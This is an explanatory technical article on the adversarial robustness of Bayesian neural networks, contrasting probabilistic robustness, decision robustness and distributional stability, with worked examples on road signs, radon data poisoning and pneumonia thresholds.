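# Robustness of a Bayesian model and robustness of its decisions

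## Posteriors, predictions, decisions and adversarial inputs

A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over its unknown parameters instead of a single best estimate. To give one answer, such as the name of a road sign, the software averages over that distribution and picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. An adversary may disturb the distribution, the answer, or both, and a test for one disturbance can miss the other.

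In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) trained a Bayesian classifier to distinguish two German road signs, the 50 km/h speed limit and the warning for construction ahead. They considered every image an adversary could make from one photograph of a speed limit sign by shifting each colour value by at most 2 steps on a 255-step scale. They proved that the probability of "speed limit" is at least 0.81 for all of these images. The probability may change, but the most probable class cannot, because 0.81 is above one half.

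They also tried a nonsense sign that belonged to neither class, and proved that neither probability ever reaches 0.75. Both therefore stay between 0.25 and 0.75, which is useful for flagging doubtful images. The proof does not establish whether the more probable class changes within that range. The researchers had trained this classifier specially for robustness, and it was right on only 72% of test images. Ordinary training reached 98%, but then they could prove nothing about any image they tried.

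Such failures also occur outside the laboratory. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), documents classifiers mistaking stop signs for speed limit signs, according to the OECD's entry on the report. It is less clear how often an attack would work on a commercial car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that, in tests on commercial systems, some published attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the location of a sign once they have detected it.

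### From prior to decision

Write $w$ for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for an output and $D$ for the training data, which consist of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. The modeller starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that expresses which parameter values are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if the parameters are $w$. For independent observations it is a product:

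$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the training data have been taken into account:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each training pair contributes one term, $\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$, to the log posterior. Deleting a pair removes its term, and duplicating one counts its term twice.

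For a new input $x$, each parameter value yields its own prediction. The posterior predictive distribution is the average of these predictions, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

Suppose three parameter values each have posterior probability 1/3, and for one photograph they give "speed limit" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The posterior predictive probability of "speed limit" is the average of these, 0.7.

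A decision also requires a loss function $L(a, y)$, the cost of taking action $a$ when the output turns out to be $y$. The Bayes decision is the action with the lowest expected loss:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_a \int L(a, y)\,p(y \mid x, D)\,dy.$$

In lecture slides, Gutmann (2025) writes the optimal action as a function of the distribution the decision-maker averages over. So if the loss and the available actions stay the same, an adversary can change the decision only by changing that distribution.

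Classifiers commonly use 0–1 loss, which is 0 for the right class and 1 for any wrong one. The expected loss of choosing class $a$ is the total probability of all the other classes:

$$\sum_{y \neq a} p(y \mid x, D) = 1 - p(a \mid x, D).$$

This is smallest when $p(a \mid x, D)$ is largest, so the Bayes decision is the most probable class.

For numerical predictions the usual choice is squared loss, $L(a, y) = (a - y)^2$. Expanding the square gives

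$$\mathbb{E}[(a - y)^2] = a^2 - 2a\,\mathbb{E}[y] + \mathbb{E}[y^2].$$

The derivative with respect to $a$ is $2a - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y]$, which is zero at $a = \mathbb{E}[y]$. The second derivative is 2, so this point is a minimum, and the Bayes decision is the predictive mean. The expected loss there is $\mathbb{E}[y^2] - \mathbb{E}[y]^2$, the variance. Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* goes through the same steps for estimating a parameter.

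The same probabilities can lead to a different decision under a different loss. Suppose the loss is 10 for overlooking a construction warning and 1 for overlooking a speed limit. When the probability of "speed limit" is 0.81, choosing "speed limit" has an expected loss of 10 × 0.19 = 1.9, while choosing "construction" has an expected loss of 0.81. The Bayes decision is therefore "construction". It would be "speed limit" only if the probability of "speed limit" exceeded 10/11, or about 0.91. The bound of 0.81, which ruled out a change of decision under 0–1 loss, does not rule one out here.

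At the other extreme, the decision-maker may have to report a whole distribution, with a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the true output. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the Bayes decision is then the predictive distribution itself, so any change in that distribution changes the decision.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also stress that a Bayes decision is optimal only relative to the beliefs behind it, and that its optimality implies nothing about how well those beliefs match reality. A decision that stays the same under attack can still have been wrong before the attack.

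### Bayesian neural networks

A neural network computes its output by passing the input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. For classification, a final function, the softmax, converts the results into probabilities. Ordinary training searches for one good set of weights. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from this distribution gives an ordinary network. The Bayes decision under 0–1 loss is the class with the highest softmax probability after averaging over these networks, and under squared loss it is the average of their outputs.

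Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a modern network, because computing $p(D)$ requires integrating a nonlinear function over thousands or millions of weights. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior, usually in one of two ways.

Variational inference turns the problem into an optimisation. The modeller picks a family of manageable distributions $q(w)$, typically Gaussians that treat every weight as independent of the others, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D))$ is equivalent to maximising

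$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)),$$

which rewards a good fit to the data and penalises distance from the prior, without any need for $p(D)$. The method is fast and works on large networks. Its weakness is the choice of family. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, point out that it carries no guarantee of reaching the exact posterior unless the optimisation problem is convex and the family contains that posterior.

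Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws networks from the posterior one after another. Each new set of weights depends on the last, and over a long run the chain visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The method needs only ratios of posterior densities, so $p(D)$ cancels. Its name comes from physics. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the negative log posterior acts as potential energy, a landscape whose valleys are the probable weights. The algorithm gives the current weights a random momentum and follows their path across this landscape, which takes it much further than small random steps would. The samples become exact in the limit of a long run, but the method needs a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues put the practical ceiling at a few hundred thousand weights, and *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo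 for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields, 2025) worked at about that scale by combining the method with variational inference. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues for sampling, collects results on image classifiers with 11 to 73 million weights in which newer samplers matched or beat methods based on optimisation.

With either approximation, the software usually estimates the predictive distribution by averaging over a finite number $S$ of sampled networks:

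$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w^{(s)}).$$

More samples make the estimate more precise, but a decision may not need that precision. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough* (2026) proposes a rule that stops sampling once the required decision is statistically certain, and easy inputs needed fewer samples. The object under test is the approximate posterior, because the deployed system averages over it, so a result for one approximation may not hold for another.

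### Adversarial perturbations and norm balls

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail. To test for such changes, or to prove that none exists, one has to state which changes count as small. The usual answer is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$T = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

This is the most common form of the perturbation set $T$, which contains every input that an adversary may substitute for the original. Definitions of robustness pair $T$ with a safe set $S$, which contains the outputs or decisions that count as acceptable.

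The choice of norm makes a large difference to which changes an adversary may make. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so an adversary may change every pixel as long as no pixel changes much. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and it limits the combined change. The traffic-sign images had 2,352 colour values, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius was 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest $\ell_2$ ball that contains every image within that $\ell_\infty$ radius has a radius of about 0.38, and it also contains images in which one colour value has moved by 97 of the 255 steps.

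Norm balls are mathematically convenient but only roughly match what adversaries do. For example, a sticker on a real sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so the resulting image falls outside any small $\ell_\infty$ ball around the original.

Researchers once had some hope that Bayesian averaging alone would protect against such perturbations. Feng and colleagues re-examined the evidence, traced several positive results to errors in code, and then used fairly simple attacks to break every Bayesian network they trained. Some of those networks had weights sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a better approximation to the posterior did not remove the problem.

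### An altered input leaves the posterior alone, and altered training data do not

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, distinguish two points at which an adversary can strike. A prediction-time attack, or evasion, alters the input to a trained model. A training-data attack, or poisoning, alters the data from which the posterior is computed. The formula for the predictive distribution makes the difference plain. If the adversary replaces the input $x$ with $x'$, the result is

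$$p(y \mid x', D) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

If the adversary replaces the training data $D$ with $D'$, it is

$$p(y \mid x, D') = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D')\,dw.$$

A prediction-time attack changes the input, and so the networks' predictions, but leaves each network's probability under $p(w \mid D)$ the same. A training-data attack changes those probabilities, which changes the predictions for every later input, including inputs that no one has tampered with.

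Posterior stability therefore means different things for the two attacks. A prediction-time attack leaves the posterior over weights unchanged, however badly the classifier fails, so a test report that calls the posterior stable is correct but gives no information about robustness to the attack. A useful test measures how far the posterior predictive distribution moves between $x$ and $x'$, and whether the Bayes decision changes with it. A training-data attack can change the posterior itself, and a tester can measure the distance between $p(w \mid D)$ and $p(w \mid D')$. This separation holds as long as the model stops learning once it is in use. If the system retrains on the inputs it receives, an input altered at prediction time also becomes altered training data.

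Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, show that an attack may need to alter very little training data to reverse a decision. They fitted a Bayesian model to radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota and used it to decide whether a new home in Lake County should have work done to lower its radon level. The work costs 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing was about 2,188, so the Bayes decision was to do the work. They then deleted seven homes from the data, all in other counties. Because the model links the counties through shared parameters, the expected health cost in Lake County fell to about 1,976 and the decision reversed. They had picked a county where the decision was already fairly close, so the example doesn't show how many deletions an attack would typically need.

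### Uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from limited data

A predictive distribution can be spread out for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outputs. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that no amount of training would make it clear which sign it shows. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when there is too little training data to single out one model, so plausible networks disagree. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

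Take two photographs for which the predictive probability of "speed limit" is 0.5. For the first, every sampled network gives 0.5. For the second, half of the networks give 1 and the other half 0. The expected loss of each action is the same in both cases, so the decision step treats the photographs alike, although the reasons for doubt are quite different. A common formula separates them by means of entropy, $H$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

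$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x, w)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big] + I(y; w).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy of the individual networks represents uncertainty due to noise, and the mutual information $I(y; w)$, which measures how much the networks disagree, represents uncertainty due to limited data. Both photographs have one bit of total uncertainty, all from noise in the first and all from disagreement between the networks in the second.

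The split depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random in most models but largely predictable in one that includes the coin's exact physical state. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that, with finite data, the two terms are only estimates of how much uncertainty more data would leave or remove, and can be far off. They prefer to measure uncertainty by the expected loss of the Bayes decision, which is the variance for squared loss and one minus the highest class probability for 0–1 loss.

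If a system can decline to answer, an adversary can change its decision by shifting only its uncertainty. Feng and colleagues tested classifiers that reject an input when its total uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and their attacks made the classifiers reject ordinary images. An adversary can also shift uncertainty by altering the training data. In a simulated regression, Naveiro and colleagues deleted and duplicated observations until the posterior variance of one coefficient had grown more than tenfold, while its posterior mean stayed close to the original value. The best point estimate of that coefficient under squared loss would barely change, but someone who acts only when the variance is low might no longer act.

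## Two definitions of robustness and how they can disagree

An ordinary neural network, with fixed weights, passes a robustness test if its output stays in the safe set $S$ for every input in the perturbation set $T$. A Bayesian neural network is a distribution over such networks, and some of them may pass while others fail. A tester can measure the probability that a network drawn from the distribution passes, or check whether the decision made by averaging the networks' outputs passes. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

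### Probabilistic robustness and decision robustness

Wicker and colleagues, who proved the road-sign results, define both properties for the same pair of sets. Write $f^w(x)$ for the output of the network with weights $w$. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network keeps its output in $S$ for every input in $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \text{Prob}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big(\forall x \in T,\ f^w(x) \in S\big),$$

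where $\forall$ means "for all". The result is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the posterior that belongs to networks that pass. A tester who needs a verdict can set a threshold and require $P_{\text{safe}}$ to reach it.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, illustrate the formula with a model of noisy points around the curve $y = x^3$. They let $T$ be all inputs from −0.2 to 0.2 and $S$ all outputs from −5 to 5. Each sampled network is a curve, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that a sampled curve stays between −5 and 5 for every input in $T$. Only the weights are random. There is no assumed distribution over inputs, so an input that would almost never occur counts as much as any other.

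Decision robustness concerns the Bayes decision under a stated loss. Wicker and colleagues write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the decision at input $x$, which the previous section wrote as $a^*(x)$, and call it robust if

$$\forall x \in T, \quad \hat{y}(x) \in S.$$

This property either holds or does not, because averaging over the weights before the decision leaves no randomness. For a classifier with 0–1 loss, a convenient choice of $S$ is the set of probability vectors in which the safe class has the highest probability. A single network is safe at $x$ if its probabilities lie in $S$, and the decision is safe at $x$ if the averaged probabilities lie in $S$.

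Wicker (2021) points out in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* that a probabilistic robustness of 0.513, for example, does not make clear whether the model is vulnerable to an adversarial example at all. Decision robustness shows this directly, but it does not show how many of the underlying networks are fragile.

### Where the terms come from

*Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) studied the "for all inputs" probability under an earlier name, probabilistic safety. It did so for Gaussian processes, which are models whose predictions at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to Bayesian neural networks and introduced a measure of "probabilistic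 robustness".

Their measure is the probability that some input in $T$ changes the prediction, so a low value is good, unlike with the measure above. Comparing figures across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

The 2019 paper also defines two versions of the measure. In the first, a network fails if its class probabilities move by more than a set tolerance anywhere in $T$. In the second, the network draws a class at random from those probabilities and fails if the class changes. Networks tend to do badly on ambiguous photographs in the second version, because two random draws can differ even when the probabilities have hardly moved. Cardelli and colleagues stress that neither version depends on a decision procedure.

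The 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues gave the formula its current form, with a general safe set, but kept the name "probabilistic safety". Wicker's 2021 doctoral thesis added "Bayesian decision robustness", and the 2023 paper gave methods for bounding both. Wicker and colleagues class the definition used in 2021 work by Berrada and colleagues, which certifies the posterior predictive distribution, as a special case of decision robustness. Other researchers have since taken up the first term. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same $P_{\text{safe}}$, with a different letter for the input set.

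### The order of the quantifiers

In the formula for $P_{\text{safe}}$, the condition "for all $x$ in $T$" is inside the probability. This means the network is drawn first, and the adversary then searches $T$ for an input that defeats it. The adversary may pick a different input for each network.

Moving "for all $x$" outside the probability gives pointwise robustness:

$$\inf_{x \in T}\ \text{Prob}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big(f^w(x) \in S\big).$$

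Here $\inf$ is the lowest value over $T$. The adversary must now choose one input before the network is drawn.

Suppose a system answers every query with a single network drawn at random. If an adversary knows which network was drawn, the system withstands the best attack with probability $P_{\text{safe}}$. If the adversary must choose the input before the draw, the probability of withstanding the best attack is the pointwise robustness. To attack a system that averages its networks, the adversary must instead find one input at which the average leads to an unsafe decision.

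Wicker and colleagues noted in 2020 that pointwise robustness can never be lower than $P_{\text{safe}}$, because a network that is safe on all of $T$ is safe at each input in $T$. The gap can be large. In an example from the 2018 paper by Cardelli and colleagues, the output at each of ten inputs is safe with probability 0.85, independently of the others, so the probability that all ten are safe is $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.197.

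That figure assumes that failures at different inputs are independent. If the same 15% of sampled functions failed at all ten inputs, the probability of safety at all ten would be 0.85. If the failures overlapped as little as possible, it would be 0, because ten sets of 15% can cover every function. A pointwise robustness of 0.85 is compatible with any $P_{\text{safe}}$ from 0 to 0.85, so the tester has to find out whether the same functions fail at each input.

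The order matters for attacks too. A tester might sample some networks, attack each one separately and average the damage. Wicker argues that this is too pessimistic as a test of the decision, because each attack uses its own input, and a real adversary can submit only one input at a time. The appropriate attack searches for a single input that does the most damage to all the sampled networks together. If $p_w(x)$ is the probability that network $w$ gives to the safe class, the relation between the two attacks is

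$$\min_{x \in T} \mathbb{E}_w[p_w(x)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\min_{x \in T} p_w(x)\Big].$$

This holds because, for any input $x$, each network's $p_w(x)$ is at least that network's minimum, and averaging over networks preserves the inequality. The right-hand side is often easier to compute, and if it exceeds one half, the decision under 0–1 loss is robust. If it doesn't, the decision may still be robust, which is one reason certifying the decision can require tighter bounds.

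### Two small examples

Both examples have three equally probable networks, two classes, 0–1 loss and a set $T$ of three inputs. A network is safe at an input if it gives the true class a probability above 0.5. The tables show the probability of the true class.

In example A, each network has its own weak input.

| Example A | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
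| Network 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Network 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Every network fails at some input in $T$, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. At each input two of the three networks are safe, so pointwise robustness is 2/3. The networks' average probability is 0.667 at every input, so the decision is robust. A tester who attacked the networks separately would find a mean worst-case probability of 0.2 and might wrongly conclude that the classifier was broken.

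In example B, two networks are barely right everywhere and the third is badly wrong at one input.

| Example B | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Network 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Network 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.383 | 0.55 |

Two of the three networks are safe on all of $T$, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 2/3. But at input 2 the average falls to 0.383 and the decision flips.

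A ranking by $P_{\text{safe}}$ would put B far ahead of A, yet only A has a robust decision. Pointwise robustness is 2/3 in both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Both measures count each network as either safe or unsafe, so a probability of 0.55 counts as much as 0.9. The Bayes decision depends on the average of the networks' probabilities. At input 2 in example B, one network is 0.45 below the threshold, which outweighs two networks that are each 0.05 above it. If the system instead took a majority vote among the networks' chosen classes, the decision in B would be robust.

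Wicker gives a less extreme example, in which five classifiers with posterior probabilities from 0.10 to 0.35 each divide a plane with a line, and $T$ is a disc around a test point. Three of the classifiers, with a total probability of 0.66, are correct on the whole disc. The fourth is wrong on the whole disc, and the fifth has a line that cuts through it. The averaged classifier's boundary passes close to the disc but doesn't touch it, so the decision is robust although $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.66. In a companion example with a numerical output, the average curve stays within the permitted range although $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.45.

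### Distributional stability

Distributional stability is how little an adversary can move a distribution, measured by a stated distance. For a prediction-time attack, the relevant quantity is the largest distance between the posterior predictive distribution at the original input $x$ and at any substitute $x'$:

$$\sup_{x' \in T}\ d\big(p(y \mid x, D),\ p(y \mid x', D)\big).$$

A small value means high stability. A common choice for $d$ is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With two classes, it is the change in the probability of either class.

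Example A is perfectly stable by this measure. The individual networks' outputs change a lot from one input to the next, but the changes cancel and the average stays the same. In example B, switching from input 1 to input 2 changes the predictive distribution by 0.167.

This measure involves neither a loss nor a safe set, so its value alone does not determine whether the decision changes. Under 0–1 loss, if the probability of the true class falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the distance is 0.35 and the decision stays the same. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the distance is only 0.02, but the decision reverses. A limit on the distance guarantees that the decision is stable only when the tester also knows how far a distribution can move before the decision changes.

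A training-data attack can change probabilistic robustness, $P_{\text{safe}}$, by at most the total variation distance between the posteriors $p(w \mid D)$ and $p(w \mid D')$. This is because $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the posterior probability of the set of safe weights, and the attack doesn't change that set, which depends only on $T$, $S$ and the network's architecture.

### When probabilistic robustness guarantees a robust decision

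Suppose that $P_{\text{safe}} = 1$ and that $S$ is the region of outputs in which the loss selects the safe action. For a classifier with a finite number of actions, the decision is then robust. The proof rests on the shape of this region. Action $a$ is better than a rival action $b$ when its expected loss is lower, that is, when

$$\sum_y \big[L(b,y) - L(a,y)\big]\, p(y) > 0.$$

The left side is a weighted sum of the class probabilities, with weights that do not depend on the network. At any input in $T$, the sum is positive for every safe network, so its average over the posterior is also positive. That average equals the same sum computed from the posterior predictive distribution. This holds for every rival $b$, so the Bayes decision is $a$ at every input in $T$.

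The region is convex, so any average of points in it also lies in it. The same reasoning applies to numerical predictions under squared loss, where the decision is the average output and $S$ is typically an interval.

The guarantee fails if $S$ does not match the loss. With the unequal losses of the earlier road-sign example, the decision is "speed limit" only if that label's probability is above 10/11. If every network gives the label a probability of 0.81 at every input, and the tester counts any probability above one half as safe, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 but the decision is "construction" everywhere.

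It also fails if $S$ is not convex. For example, suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right, so that a steering value is safe if it is at most −1 or at least 1. If half of the networks output −1 and the other half output 1, every network is safe, but the Bayes decision under squared loss is their average, 0, and the car drives straight at the obstacle.

In practice $P_{\text{safe}}$ is rarely exactly 1. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior gives some probability to every region of weights, and some networks in those regions will usually fail. A weaker condition is enough if the safe networks are confident. For a classifier with 0–1 loss, we can count a network as safe at an input only if it gives the true class a probability higher than that of any other class by at least a margin $m$.

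Let $r$ be the share of networks that are safe at some input. For any rival class, the safe networks favour the true class by at least $m$. The remaining share, $1 - r$, can favour the rival by at most 1. On average, then, the true class leads by at least

$$r\,m - (1 - r) = r(1 + m) - 1,$$

which is positive whenever $r > 1/(1+m)$. Since $r$ is at least $P_{\text{safe}}$ at every input, the decision is robust if

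$$P_{\text{safe}} > \frac{1}{1+m}.$$

$P_{\text{safe}}$ must exceed 0.909 when the margin is 0.1 and 0.667 when it is 0.5. Even with a margin of 1, it must exceed one half. For two classes, the same threshold follows from an inequality in the 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues. They showed that if every safe network gives a class a probability above $a$, the average probability for that class is at least $a \cdot P_{\text{safe}}$ throughout $T$. Setting $a = (1+m)/2$ and requiring this lower bound to exceed one half gives the threshold $1/(1+m)$.

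Nobody can improve this threshold without knowing more about the networks. If the safe networks have a margin of exactly $m$, and all the others are certain of the same wrong class at the same input, the decision can flip whenever $P_{\text{safe}}$ is below $1/(1+m)$. A larger margin lowers the threshold, but fewer networks then count as safe, so the tester can try several values of $m$ and needs only one that works.

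The derivation used only the share of networks that are safe at each input, so pointwise robustness above $1/(1+m)$ is also enough to make the decision robust. In example A, the safe networks have a margin of 0.8, so the threshold is 0.556. Pointwise robustness is 0.667, which explains why the decision is robust even though $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. In example B, the margin is only 0.1, so the threshold is 0.909, well above the pointwise robustness of 0.667.

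Other losses change the threshold. If choosing "speed limit" requires its average probability to be above 10/11, and every safe network gives it at least 0.95, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ has to exceed (10/11)/0.95, or about 0.957, to guarantee that choice.

For numerical predictions, there may be no threshold below 1 that $P_{\text{safe}}$ can exceed to guarantee a safe decision. Probabilities cannot fall below 0, which limits how far a few bad networks can pull down the average, but numerical outputs may be unbounded. Suppose outputs between −1 and 1 are safe, 99% of the networks output 0, and the other 1% output 200. Under squared loss, the Bayes decision is the average, 2, which is unsafe although $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.99. Under absolute loss, it is the median of the predictive distribution. If the model adds no noise to the networks' outputs, the median at each input is safe whenever more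 than half of the networks' outputs there are inside the safe interval.

### A robust decision leaves the value of $P_{\text{safe}}$ open

There is no result in the other direction, because a decision can be robust with any value of $P_{\text{safe}}$ from 0 to 1. In Example A, the decision is robust and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. More networks make the contrast sharper. With 100 equally probable networks, each with its own weak input out of 100, the average probability of the true class is 0.893 at every input. The decision is far from flipping, but no network passes on all of $T$. Replacing some of these networks with ones that give the true class a probability of 0.9 at every input raises $P_{\text{safe}}$ by their share of the posterior and leaves the decision robust.

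This again happens because different networks can be weak at different inputs. A network's failure at any one input removes its entire weight from $P_{\text{safe}}$, but the decision changes only if enough networks fail badly enough at the same input.

With three or more classes, the decision can be robust even if every network is wrong at every input. Suppose the true class is the first of three, and two equally probable networks give the probabilities (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) throughout $T$. Neither network would choose the first class, but their average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the Bayes decision does. The decision is therefore robust, although pointwise robustness and $P_{\text{safe}}$ are both 0. This cannot happen with two classes, because if every network gives the true class a probability below one half at an input, so does their average.

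A low $P_{\text{safe}}$ is therefore not evidence that an attack on the deployed classifier exists. To find an attack, the tester has to look for an input where the failures coincide.

### How far apart the measures are on trained networks

Examples A and B are artificial, and the two measures may be closer on trained networks. Wicker compared them on 250 images of handwritten digits, using a Bayesian network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, and found that the measures differed by only a couple of hundredths. They were also strongly linked on a two-class set of German traffic signs.

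This is fairly weak evidence that one measure can substitute for the other. The digit estimates had a tolerated error of 0.1, several times the reported difference. The measurement method also brings the two measures closer together. In the version that uses proved bounds on each sampled network, Wicker estimated the decision measure by averaging the networks' separate worst cases, which is the right-hand side of the inequality above. This average lets the adversary use a different input for each network, as $P_{\text{safe}}$ does. In example A this procedure would give 0.2, but the true worst-case average is 0.667.

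The networks may also have been unusually similar. Wicker sampled them from Gaussian approximations, each centred on a single set of weights, and networks with similar weights probably share many weak inputs. Networks from separate training runs, or from a sampler that reaches very different weights, could be closer to example A.

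## Choosing the question, the loss and the safe set

The measures in the previous section can give conflicting results, so the tester has to choose between them before testing starts. The choice depends mainly on what the deployed software does with its posterior.

### How the system uses its posterior

If the software averages its networks and acts under a known loss, the tester should test the decision. If the software answers with one network drawn at random, the tester should use $P_{\text{safe}}$ when the adversary may know which network was drawn, and pointwise robustness otherwise.

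Some systems fall in between, such as software that draws ten new networks for each query and averages them. This software can give different answers to the same photograph without any attack, so the tester should treat each average of ten as a single draw and measure how often such an average is safe.

Sometimes software only reports probabilities, and several users with different or unknown losses act on them. Suppose a hospital system reports the probability of pneumonia, and each clinic treats patients above its own threshold. If an attack moves the probability from 0.35 to 0.25, the decision changes only for clinics with a threshold between those values. The width of that range, 0.10, is the total variation distance between the two predictions. Distributional stability is therefore the right thing to test when the thresholds are unknown. If the tester knows all the thresholds, testing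 each clinic's decision is more informative.

Wicker and colleagues give their own guidance in an appendix cited in the 2024 version of their certification paper. To show that a decision is correct, they recommend bounding the averaged output from below and above. For uncertainty due to noise in classification, they recommend an upper bound on the averaged class probabilities, to show that the model never becomes confident. For uncertainty due to limited data, they recommend bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$. They reason that if no class has a high $P_{\text{safe}}$ around an unfamiliar input, the networks do not all predict the same class. For numerical outputs, their summary table lists $P_{\text{safe}}$ for both kinds of uncertainty, but their text handles noise by bounding the average of the networks' predicted variances.

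The advice on correctness follows from the definitions, but the advice on uncertainty needs more care. An averaged probability does not separate noise from disagreement between networks, as the two photographs with a probability of 0.5 showed. A low $P_{\text{safe}}$ for every class proves disagreement only if $T$ is a single input. Suppose every network predicts "speed limit" at one input in $T$ and "construction" at another. No network predicts the same class throughout $T$, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0 for both classes, yet the networks never disagree. To prove that the system is uncertain at every input, the tester needs an upper bound on each averaged probability.

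In the 2024 version, Wicker and colleagues use $P_{\text{safe}}$ for handwritten digits and decision robustness for chest X-rays, because they consider diagnosing pneumonia safety-critical. It seems better to choose the measure by how the software uses its posterior than by how much is at stake. A diagnostic system that used one randomly drawn network would still need a test of single networks, such as $P_{\text{safe}}$.

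### Which changes matter depends on the loss

Wicker stresses that the loss is separate from the likelihood. A training script usually minimises a function derived from the likelihood, so the tester has to get the loss from whoever suffers the consequences of mistakes.

Suppose a system reads chest X-rays and decides whether to treat for pneumonia. Missing a case costs 10 and treating a healthy patient costs 1. If the probability of pneumonia is $p$, the expected loss is $1-p$ for treating and $10p$ for not treating. The system should treat when

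$$1 - p < 10p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.091.$$

It will often treat patients who are probably healthy. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

An attack that lowers $p$ from 0.30 to 0.12 does not change the decision, because both values are above the threshold. A drop from 0.10 to 0.08 is only one-ninth as large, but it reverses the decision because it crosses the threshold.

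A test that checks only the most probable class can miss such reversals. If $p$ rises from 0.05 to 0.20, "healthy" is still the most probable class, but the system now treats a patient it would have sent home. If $p$ falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the most probable class is still "healthy", but a patient who may be ill now goes untreated.

Standard software makes this mistake easy to make. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the `predict` method uses a threshold of 0.5 for two classes by default. According to its documentation, this threshold is most likely not optimal when a cost matrix specifies the loss for each error. A test script that calls `predict` before and after an attack would miss every reversal in the examples above.

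For two classes, Wicker and colleagues give the threshold for choosing class $i$ as $K_i/(K_0+K_1)$. Here $K_i$ must be the cost of wrongly choosing class $i$. A tester who enters the cost of missing class $i$ gets a threshold of 10/11 for pneumonia instead of 1/11. The formula doesn't extend to more than two classes. With three classes and equal costs, it would give a threshold of 1/3, which two classes can exceed at once. With more than two classes, the tester should compare expected losses directly, as lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a machine learning group in Munich, recommend.

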